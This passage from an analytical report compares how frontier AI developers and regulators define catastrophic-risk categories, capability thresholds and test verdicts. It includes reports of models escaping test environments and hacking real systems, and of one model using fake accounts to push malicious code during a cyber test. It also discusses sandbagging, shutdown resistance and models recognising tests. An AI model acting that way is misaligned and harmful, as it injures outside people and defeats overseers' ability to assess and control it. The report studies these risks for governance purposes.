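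*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem of persuasion but denied that this excused OpenAI. Its main objection was that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category", the label for risks that the company studies without yet setting thresholds. That seems the stronger complaint, because doubt about how to measure a danger is a reason to study it, and OpenAI did make nuclear weapons a research category.

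Other rule-makers moved in the opposite direction. The EU Code, published in July 2025, made harmful manipulation one of its four compulsory risks. The Code uses the term for the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. In September, Google DeepMind added a category with the same name. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the company's definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in certain high-stakes settings. The company told Axios it had developed new tests for this, some with human participants.

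OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has since reintroduced manipulation, naming it as a systemic risk that includes influence operations and election interference. The framework sets out three levels of danger for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring how people use a model works better for this risk than testing the model before release.

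That argument has some merit, because the success of an influence operation depends on fake accounts, the audience and the platform, none of which a laboratory test reproduces well. But monitoring only begins once people have the model, and it works badly for models whose weights anyone can download. Google DeepMind's studies may show whether tests with human participants can give a useful warning earlier. For now, the obligation to assess this risk comes from Europe. California's definition of catastrophe would not cover a model swaying an election without killing anyone or destroying property.

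### The missing cyber category at Anthropic

Anthropic is the only company in the table without a category for cyberattacks. Version 2.2 of its policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate. Version 3.0, from February 2026, did not set a cyber threshold, and neither did the four updates that followed. Version 3.4 was the newest version listed on Anthropic's page as of its last update on 2 December 2026.

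The policy does not explain the omission. Anthropic says it wants to keep the document focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and it may believe that few cyberattacks would meet its high bar. OpenAI, by contrast, reasons that a model able to break into any software could let a single attacker cause a catastrophe through military or industrial systems, or through OpenAI's own computers.

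Anthropic does act on cyber risk outside the policy. *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extended its restrictions to new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic would hold back its newest model and limit employees' use of it. Without better safeguards, the model was more likely to help malicious users or to take unauthorized actions such as hacking. The filters that detect misuse were not yet good enough, and Amodei said the delay could last beyond January.

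Anthropic has made an expensive decision about hacking without having a category for it, but the lack of a category makes such decisions harder to predict and check. When OpenAI announced in September that Astra had reached its "Critical" level, anyone could look up what that meant. OpenAI believed that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic has published no equivalent description of the hacking ability that would make it delay a model, so outsiders cannot tell whether it acted early or late, or whether it would do the same next time.

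Some incidents in 2026 also involved both cyberattacks and loss of control. Johnson reports that over the summer, models from several companies escaped from their test environments, and some hacked into real systems while pursuing a goal. One, an unreleased OpenAI model, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's cyber category already partly covered such events, since it mentions models that could get around the company's own containment and monitoring. Under Anthropic's policy, they would most naturally count as misalignment. In California, they could count as cyberattacks or evasions of control, but only if they risked harm on the statutory scale. The same events will therefore produce different totals for each category under these systems.

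### Short lists and long lists

Companies defend short lists mainly as a way to focus. Each category needs a theory of how the harm would happen, tests that experts have checked, and safeguards that someone has tried to break. A company that spreads this work over thirty risks may do all of it badly. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. Google DeepMind (2025) gave a similar reason for sharpening the definitions of its capability levels in September 2025.

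The other argument concerns measurability, since a threshold that nobody can test gives false comfort. For example, much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is secret, so a company can't properly study how much its model would help someone build one without access to classified information. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to its research categories partly for this reason and partly because fissile material is hard to get. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about these weapons.

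These criteria favour harms that people already understand. A risk with no good test stays off the list, which gives companies less reason to pay for one. OpenAI's requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable also excludes damage that builds up slowly, such as growing dependence on AI for advice or a gradual loss of trust in genuine evidence. Each year's damage may look repairable even when the total is not. China's framework and the EU's wider search for risks could cover such harms, and Nvidia's policy includes large-scale discrimination, which no other company in the table lists.

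Long lists of harms can also fail to change what developers do. China's framework lists biased outputs, job losses and weapons of mass destruction together, and a developer could write a paragraph on each without changing how it releases a model. The Code partly avoids this by requiring a full assessment of four risks and a search for others.

Some companies have arrived at a similar division. OpenAI's research categories include "sandbagging", which means performing worse on a test than the model could, and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. These categories have no thresholds of their own, but they can change how OpenAI treats the tracked risks. For example, if a model might be sandbagging, the company must find a way around it or assume that the model is more capable than its score indicates. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.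 Its framework has one for stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to hide what it is doing and to recognize its own circumstances.

A short list of risks backed by a public watch list keeps most of the benefit of focus and reduces the risk of neglect, if the company says what evidence would move a risk between the lists. OpenAI's criteria come close to doing this. They would be more convincing if the company also explained which criterion each excluded risk fails.

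## How developers define levels of danger

After listing a harm, a developer still has to decide how capable a model must be before it counts as dangerous. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that nine of the twelve company policies in METR's survey set capability thresholds. They judge that the companies chose these thresholds ad hoc and gave little justification for them.

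### Anthropic

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, sorted models into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. An ASL described both a kind of model and the safeguards it needed. In October 2024, Anthropic narrowed "ASL" to mean only a set of safeguards and added a list of capability thresholds to determine when a model needed them.

The same revision relaxed one of the triggers for stronger safeguards, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify stronger safeguards, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that led to more testing and faster preparation. In March 2025, the company also dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level by the time it had models at the current one, explaining that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels. A single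 number can't describe a model that is close to expert in biology but still a poor AI researcher.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, largely replaced the levels with a table of four thresholds. As of version 3.4, they cover AI systems that can do the following:

- *Known weapons*: significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
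- *New weapons*: stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.
- *Sabotage*: plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, because people rely on the system heavily and give it wide access to sensitive assets.
- *Automated research*: fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself.

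The sabotage threshold depends on both what a model can do and how people use it. The same model might cross the threshold while running much of a laboratory's internal research, but not while answering customers' questions about phone bills.

The table lists what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the industry, it mostly recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low. Earlier versions of the policy listed specific controls, but Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models. The new approach is more flexible, but Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, which makes their assessments harder to compare. Anthropic still uses the term "ASL" as a label for safeguards already in place.

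The thresholds have kept changing since. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". It also revised its threshold for new weapons in May.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's trial framework had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The April 2025 version kept only the top two. The LessWrong review *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* sets out the case for dropping Low and Medium. Every model was at least Low, and everyone agreed that OpenAI could release a Medium one, so neither label affected a decision. But outsiders could see from a Medium rating that a model was getting closer to High. Now they have to work that out from the test results.

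Under OpenAI's two remaining levels, a High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a Critical one creates a new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

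OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers instead. For biological and chemical weapons, the top two reuse the wording of High and Critical from the Preparedness Framework, and the cyber tiers stay close to it. Yet OpenAI sets a far lower bar for severe harm in the Frontier Governance Framework. If the definition of harm determined the capability thresholds, the lower bar should have produced lower thresholds. The identical wording suggests that OpenAI chose the capabilities by judgement and that the casualty figures had little influence on the choice.

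The document for regulators adds tiers for loss of control. The lowest describes a model that deceives people only in narrow situations and with heavy prompting. The highest describes one so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably establish whether it has escaped human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework and needed a broader approach beyond it. This is a milder change than the rewrite Constantin reported. In September, OpenAI was working on a separate framework for safety cases. In November, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which arranges safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. None of these documents replaced the High and Critical levels,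 and OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor by early December 2026.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind introduced its Critical Capability Levels in May 2024, in the first of four versions of the framework listed on its *Frontier safety* page. To set a level, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines the level as the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to cause that harm. The current framework has one level each for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and two for AI research.

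On 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower than its critical levels and meant for risks that are "significant" but not yet "severe". One covers CBRN weapons. Another covers stealth and situational awareness, and a model reaches it when the company cannot rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, says the new levels start a proportionate process of assessment and mitigation before a model reaches a critical level.

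Google DeepMind added a lower level a year after OpenAI removed two. Google DeepMind does some work when a model reaches its new level, whereas reaching OpenAI's Medium level changed little. Google DeepMind still has no tracked level for cyberattacks or manipulation, although it may add more levels as its analysis develops.

### Meta, xAI and a Chinese framework

Meta's 2025 framework describes catastrophes the company wants to prevent and ranks a model by how much it would help cause one. OpenAI says this framework partly influenced its own criteria for choosing risks. xAI's 2025 policy relies instead on scores on particular benchmarks. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, proposed a framework with red lines for unacceptable risks and yellow lines as early warnings.

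A benchmark score is the easiest of these to check, because anyone who can run the test can see whether a model passes. But the test may measure the danger badly, or stop measuring it well as attackers find new ways to use models.

### Biological weapons, side by side

Biological and chemical weapons allow the closest comparison because all three leading developers have thresholds for them. The table paraphrases their policies. "Uplift" means how much more someone can do with a model than without it, and "CDC" stands for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

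| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | Severity | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People or groups with a basic technical background, such as a first degree in science | Making or obtaining a chemical or biological weapon, and using it | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Not stated |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 |
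| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Not stated in the threshold | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model runs the equipment itself | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or making a regulated or new biological one without human help | For new threats, comparable to a new agent in the CDC's most dangerous class | Not stated |
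| Google DeepMind, tracked | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in the company's reference scenarios, including nuclear and radiological ones | Significant but not severe | No generative AI |
| Google DeepMind, critical | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in the same kinds of scenario | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |

OpenAI and Anthropic describe the people a model might help mainly by their training, while Google DeepMind describes them by their resources. A wealthy cult whose members know no biology would be novices in OpenAI's sense but may have too many resources to fit Google DeepMind's description. A postdoctoral researcher with a grudge and no money would fit Google DeepMind's description but would not be a novice. A model that helped only one of them could therefore cross one company's threshold and not the other's.

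Even the two thresholds based on training might not be met at the same time. OpenAI's is met once a novice can create a known threat. Anthropic's also requires that the person could use the weapon, which may be harder than making it. But Anthropic counts help with obtaining a weapon, which OpenAI does not mention.

OpenAI's threshold for new weapons concerns models that help an expert, while Anthropic's concerns models that replace one. Suppose a model lets a leading specialist do something that no specialist could do before. OpenAI's Critical level would apply if the result were dangerous enough, but Anthropic's threshold might not, because a team would still need to recruit the specialist. Google DeepMind has no separate level for new weapons.

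The worst cases are roughly similar in severity. OpenAI expects that if more people could create a new threat of the kind it has in mind, millions could die, a toll on the scale of COVID-19's. The thresholds for known weapons are vaguer.

### What a model can do and how much harm to expect

Most of OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds describe additional expected harm. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity without reaching Google DeepMind's level, even though both companies are concerned with roughly the same danger.

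Their formula for the expected harm from one kind of attack shows why:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals attack mid-sized companies 10,000 times a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The expected harm is 10,000 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $1 billion a year. If a model that can run the whole attack by itself doubles the number of attempts, and 2% still succeed, the expected harm doubles to $2 billion. But if the companies use AI to find and repair their own weak points, the success rate might fall to 1%, and the expected harm would stay at $1 billion.

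The model has the same abilities in both cases, and they match OpenAI's description of High. It adds expected harm only in the first case, and reaches Google DeepMind's level only if another billion dollars in harm a year counts as "severe scale".

The mismatch can also occur in the opposite direction. Suppose a weaker model automates neither a whole attack nor the search for flaws, but writes such convincing emails that 5% of the original 10,000 attacks succeed. The expected harm still rises to 2.5 billion dollars, more than in either of the other cases. Neither kind of threshold is reliably stricter, so the two are not comparable.

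How a developer releases a model also affects its risk. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm that AI makes possible by an exposure factor, which is 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's public interface and lower when only selected users can. It can exceed 1 when anyone can download the weights. Google DeepMind defines its levels for a model without mitigations, so restricting access would mainly affect its decision about release, not whether the model had reached the level.

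Expected harm is closer to what people care about, but a capability is much easier to test before release. Even existing harm is hard to measure. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about 500 billion dollars a year for global cybercrime, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 billion to a trillion. The losses people reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only 16.6 billion. If a model added 20 billion dollars a year, the increase would be too small to detect given that uncertainty. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any estimate.

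In practice, the two approaches are more similar than their wording suggests. Google DeepMind can't observe the harm from an unreleased model, so its assessments rely heavily on tests of what the model can do. It then has to judge how much harm to expect from those capabilities, and outsiders can't check that judgement unless the company publishes its reasoning. OpenAI made a similar judgement when it chose which capabilities to call High, but did so in advance and in public.

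### Fixed baselines

How much a model helps depends on what it is compared with, and the choice of comparison can determine whether a result sounds alarming. Suppose 10% of students pass an exam using only textbooks, 30% pass with a chatbot from 2023, and 40% pass with a new model. The new model quadruples the pass rate compared with textbooks but raises it by only a third compared with the old chatbot.

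OpenAI's baseline for novices is the tools available in 2021. This is close to Google DeepMind's baseline of no generative AI, since ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022. Anthropic's baseline for new weapons is the best AI models of 2023, which included capable chatbots, so any help those chatbots could give doesn't count towards the threshold. Anthropic names no baseline for known weapons, so it is unclear what "significantly help" should be measured against.

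A single company can also use different baselines for different risks. For biology, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and for AI research, with its own researchers' situation in 2024. Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI's cyber thresholds specify no baseline.

When the baseline is tied to a specific year, small increases in the help that models give novices add up across releases. But the comparison becomes more artificial over time. To measure uplift over the tools of 2021, researchers need a control group that works without AI, and a real attacker in 2026 would not work that way. A threshold based on such a baseline would also stop distinguishing between leading models if they all passed it.

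### Marginal risk and moving baselines

A developer can instead compare its model with whatever is available when it makes its decision, including rivals' models. The risk its model adds is called marginal risk. If anyone can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards, another model with good safeguards may add very little danger.

All three leading developers allow this reasoning. Google DeepMind still uses a world without generative AI as the baseline for judging whether a model has reached a level of danger. But when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It may also treat its own security as adequate if that security matches what other developers provide for similar models. OpenAI's risk assessment also depends partly on other developers' behaviour, according to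 Anterola and colleagues.

Anthropic's policy used to commit the company to reducing its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that a careful developer that pauses alone may leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

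The marginal-risk argument is reasonable for a single decision, but risk can build up when many developers use it one after another. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, and each new model raises it by 10% compared with the models already available. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little risk. After twenty releases, however, the chance is about 6.7 times higher (1.1^20), or roughly 1 in 150. A developer who looks only at marginal risk will miss this increase, because each new model is compared with a baseline that includes the risk added by earlier ones.

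Two developers can also use marginal risk to justify keeping dangerous models available. If their models are equally dangerous and have equally weak filters, each can say that withdrawing its own would achieve little while the other remained. Each is right about what it can achieve alone, but both models then stay available, even though withdrawing both would remove the danger.

Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. The company must analyze the absolute risk that each threat still poses after safeguards, and it promises to acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if its own contribution is small. If it judges that the risk from the whole industry is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the marginal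 risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. These rules don't prevent total risk from rising, but they make a rise harder to overlook if Anthropic's estimates of absolute risk are sound.

### Converting one AI research threshold into another

The thresholds for automated AI research are worded very differently, but some can be converted into a common unit. Each company sets one condition for what the AI can do and another for how fast AI progresses.

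| Company | Condition on ability | Condition on pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical (either is enough) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic (either is enough) | Replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Twice the normal rate of progress, plausibly because of automation |
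| Google DeepMind (two separate levels) | Automates the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of the model's use |

OpenAI's condition on pace means progress at five times the normal speed. If "several months" means three, those three months bring as much progress as 15 normal ones. If progress then returns to normal for the other nine months, the year as a whole contains

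(3 × 5) + (9 × 1) = 15 + 9 = 24 months of progress.

Anthropic defines "double the rate of progress" as two years' worth of progress (also 24 months) in one year. The same year would therefore meet OpenAI's condition and produce the total that Anthropic requires.

Months of AI progress can be added together because adding them is the same as multiplying the increases they bring. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and training methods that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold increase overall. Two normal years bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Splitting those two years into fifteen months and nine months gives factors of about 15.6 and 5.2, which also multiply to 81.

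The match depends on several assumptions:

- *"Several" means three.* OpenAI gives no number. Two fast months would give only 20 months of progress in the year, and four would give 28.
- *The rest of the year is normal.* If progress stayed at five times the usual speed, the year would contain 60 months of progress.
- *Both companies mean the same thing by "normal".* OpenAI uses the pace of 2024. Anthropic requires a doubling of both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models, in each case without significant help from AI. If that pace were one and a half times the pace of 2024, Anthropic would require 36 months of 2024-style progress. The year in the example would supply only 15 + 13.5 = 28.5.
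- *Both companies measure the same progress.* OpenAI refers to generations of models, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, and Anthropic to AI capabilities overall.

Even if all of these hold, the two conditions are not interchangeable. A year of steady progress at twice the normal speed also contains 24 months of progress, which is Anthropic's total, but its pace falls far short of the five times normal speed that OpenAI's condition requires.

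The burst in the worked example could have the opposite result. It would meet OpenAI's condition, but Anthropic might decide that its own was not met, because it also requires that the trend, if it continued, seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Nine months at normal speed after a three-month burst would suggest that the acceleration had ended. However, Anthropic's threshold covers expected doublings as well as observed ones, so it could already have applied during the fast months if the company had thought they would continue.

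The conditions on pace would not be met if AI took over most of the research at a laboratory just as other sources of progress declined, leaving overall progress at its usual speed. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that it would not treat this as crossing its threshold, reasoning that the trend might simply continue if the decline kept offsetting the help from AI. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's pace conditions both require progress to speed up. The conditions on ability would apply only once AI could replace the researchers entirely or, at OpenAI, outperform them. OpenAI's High level, which is lower, would probably apply earlier, since it requires only a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

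## How test results become a verdict

No test shows directly whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The developer has to choose tests, get the model's best performance on them and decide what the scores mean. Someone then has to make the final judgement. Two companies with the same threshold could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

### Choosing the tests

The cheapest tests are lists of questions with known answers. In cybersecurity, testers also use capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden data. They also use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must carry out a whole attack. In biology, the most expensive tests are trials in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. More realistic tests come closer to what the thresholds describe, but they take longer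 and cost more.

Developers often rely on private tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify that a model has crossed a threshold, as Anterola and colleagues note. Secrecy is reasonable because published questions can end up in a model's training data, and a good set of questions about weapons might help an attacker. But two private tests of the same skill may differ in difficulty, so outsiders can't tell which model is more dangerous from a score of 60% at one company and 50% at another.

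A government tester can run the same test on models from several companies, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does with its cyber ranges. But AISI depends on developers for early access. Martino Lena (2026) writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

Tests also become too easy. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on earlier trends and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

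By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This means models were scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. A saturated test can show that a model has at least a certain ability, but it can't show that the model lacks a greater one, which a developer needs to know to declare the model below a threshold.

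### Getting the model's best performance

A low score may mean that a model lacks a skill, or that the testers gave it poor tools, unclear instructions or too little time. Attackers can keep experimenting after a model is released, so testers try to find out what it can do at its best, a process called elicitation.

One of the main choices in testing is how much computing a model may use. The Decoder reported that AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on its cyber range in April 2026, and that their scores were still rising at that limit. A company that stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded lower scores, and an attacker who could pay for more than 100 million might get better performance than AISI measured.

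The number of attempts matters too. A model that completes an attack in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of completing it at least once in five, if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.7^5). Which figure to report depends on whether a criminal would be caught after one failure or could keep trying.

The way testers count refusals also affects the score. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 35 and refuses 25. Its score is 40% if refusals count as failures, 53% if they are left out and 65% if they count as successes. OpenAI counted them as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra, assuming the model could have done the tasks. Martino Lena considers this defensible, but points out that it is a choice about whether to risk overestimating or underestimating the model's abilities, and that OpenAI does not distinguish it from a technical decision in its system card (the report published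 with the model).

AISI tests the model with its cyber safeguards turned off. This measures the model's underlying ability better, but it is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could get the released product to do.

### The cyber range results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take human experts about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones.

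In May, AISI published results for a later version of the same model, which Shah (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs.

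In December, AISI reported results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) found that both models solved it in every run they completed.

| Model | Range | Result | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | No completed runs; 16 steps on average | April |
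| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 runs; 22 steps on average | April |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 runs | May |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 runs | May |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 runs | May |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No successful attempts | December |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run | December |

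On these figures, GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview and completed half as many runs as the newer version. Ten runs per model are too few to be sure that the newer version was better. If the two models were equally good and nine of their twenty runs succeeded, chance would produce a gap of three or more runs about 37% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is separate evidence that it had improved.

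Even a real gap in completed runs can come from a small difference in skill. Anterola and colleagues model an attack as a chain in which every phase has to succeed, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each phase. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model with a 96.3% chance of passing each one would complete about 30% of its runs, and a model with a 98.4% chance would complete about 60%. The average number of steps completed is less sensitive to this effect. On average, Opus 4.6 got halfway through the network, although it never completed the attack.

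The formal outcomes for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview differed because of the two companies' policies. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity, while Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to trigger, whatever it scored on this range.

Despite the missing threshold, Anthropic treated Mythos Preview as dangerous and applied safeguards. Shah reports that Anthropic considered the model too powerful for general release and launched it alongside Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity initiative. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) puts the initiative's value at more than $100 million and also covers sceptics who compared the model with GPT-5.5. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic has since added cyber safeguards to models that it does release generally, such as Claude Fable 5.

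OpenAI's verdict also required judgement. Its High level refers to attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery of flaws that matter in practice. The Last Ones is a weakly defended range, so a model could complete it without meeting either description. OpenAI therefore needed other evidence or an assumption about how the result would carry over to a better-protected network. Zero Energy is closer to the targets OpenAI's thresholds describe. The December results fit OpenAI's September verdict that Astra had reached Critical, although that level refers to many real systems and Zero Energy is a single simulation.

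Verdicts also go out of date quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Task length would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded both trends.

### Biological uplift trials

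In an uplift trial, the uplift is 2 if people with the model score twice as high on a task as people without it. Anthropic treated an uplift of 2 as a warning signal in its biology trials, and measured 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5.

Both figures are below 2, but without confidence intervals they don't show that the true uplift is below 2. Suppose a trial has ten people in each group. The group without the model averages 30 points out of 100 and the group with it averages 59, so the uplift is 1.97. If one person in the group without the model had slept badly and scored ten points lower, that group's average would be 29 and the uplift would be 2.03, which would change whether the result counts as a warning signal.

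The ratio also doesn't show how many more people can do a task with a model's help. If one model raises the number who succeed from 5 in 100 to 10 in 100, the uplift is 2, and five more people per 100 can do the task. If a second model raises the number from 45 to 85, the uplift is 1.89, but 40 more people per 100 can do it. The second model would stay below a twofold signal even though it enabled eight times as many people to do the task.

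Trial results can overstate or understate the risk of real harm. Someone who writes a better plan with a model's help may still fail in the laboratory, but a determined attacker may have months to practise, while a trial participant may have only hours. A more precise uplift figure would help, but researchers would still have to connect it to the chance of an attack.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

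When tests can't show whether a model is above a threshold, a developer can treat it as if it were. This is called precautionary classification, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have used it for biological risk. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not established that the model needed them. That July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

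OpenAI later took a similar approach to cybersecurity. In August 2026, it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. It slowed the model's development and paused some work, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI still described its evidence as preliminary. It confirmed the classification in September.

The case for precaution is that one of the two possible errors can do more harm than the other. If a developer wrongly places a model above a threshold, it pays for unnecessary safeguards and annoys some customers. If it wrongly places the model below the threshold, people may get help with a weapon, and reclassifying the model later won't undo that. Precaution also lets a developer act while a slow trial is still running.

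But outsiders learn less about what a model can do from a precautionary label, since a model may be rated High because it passed hard tests or only because its developer couldn't show that it would fail them. As tests saturate, developers will be able to rule out less, and a company that applied the rule consistently would eventually put almost every new model above the threshold. The rule is also much easier to follow when a higher classification requires better filters than when it requires stopping a profitable project, so how a developer acts on doubt at its highest risk levels is a better sign of how cautious it is.

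### Models that recognize a test

Dangerous-capability tests assume that the model is trying, and behaviour tests assume that it would act the same way outside the test. Both assumptions can fail if the model recognizes that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

In a biology trial, a model that detected that it was being tested might give vaguer answers than it would give a real user. The measured uplift would then be too low, and a measured value of 1.97 would be even weaker evidence that the true value was below 2. Adding participants wouldn't correct this, because the model could give all of them vaguer answers.

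The error in behaviour tests can be large even if a model recognizes only some of them. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves 10% of the time in the other tests and in real use. Testers will see it misbehave in 2% of tests, a fifth of the rate in real use.

A cyber test AISI reported in August 2026 shows how hard it is to interpret good behaviour. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organizations. In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

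Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they detected that they were being tested. The two explanations predict the same test results but very different behaviour after release, so a higher pass rate can't show which is correct.

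AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. This protects outsiders, but a model may also find it easier to recognize an isolated network as a test. Among the limitations of its misalignment assessment, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

### Inside and outside judges

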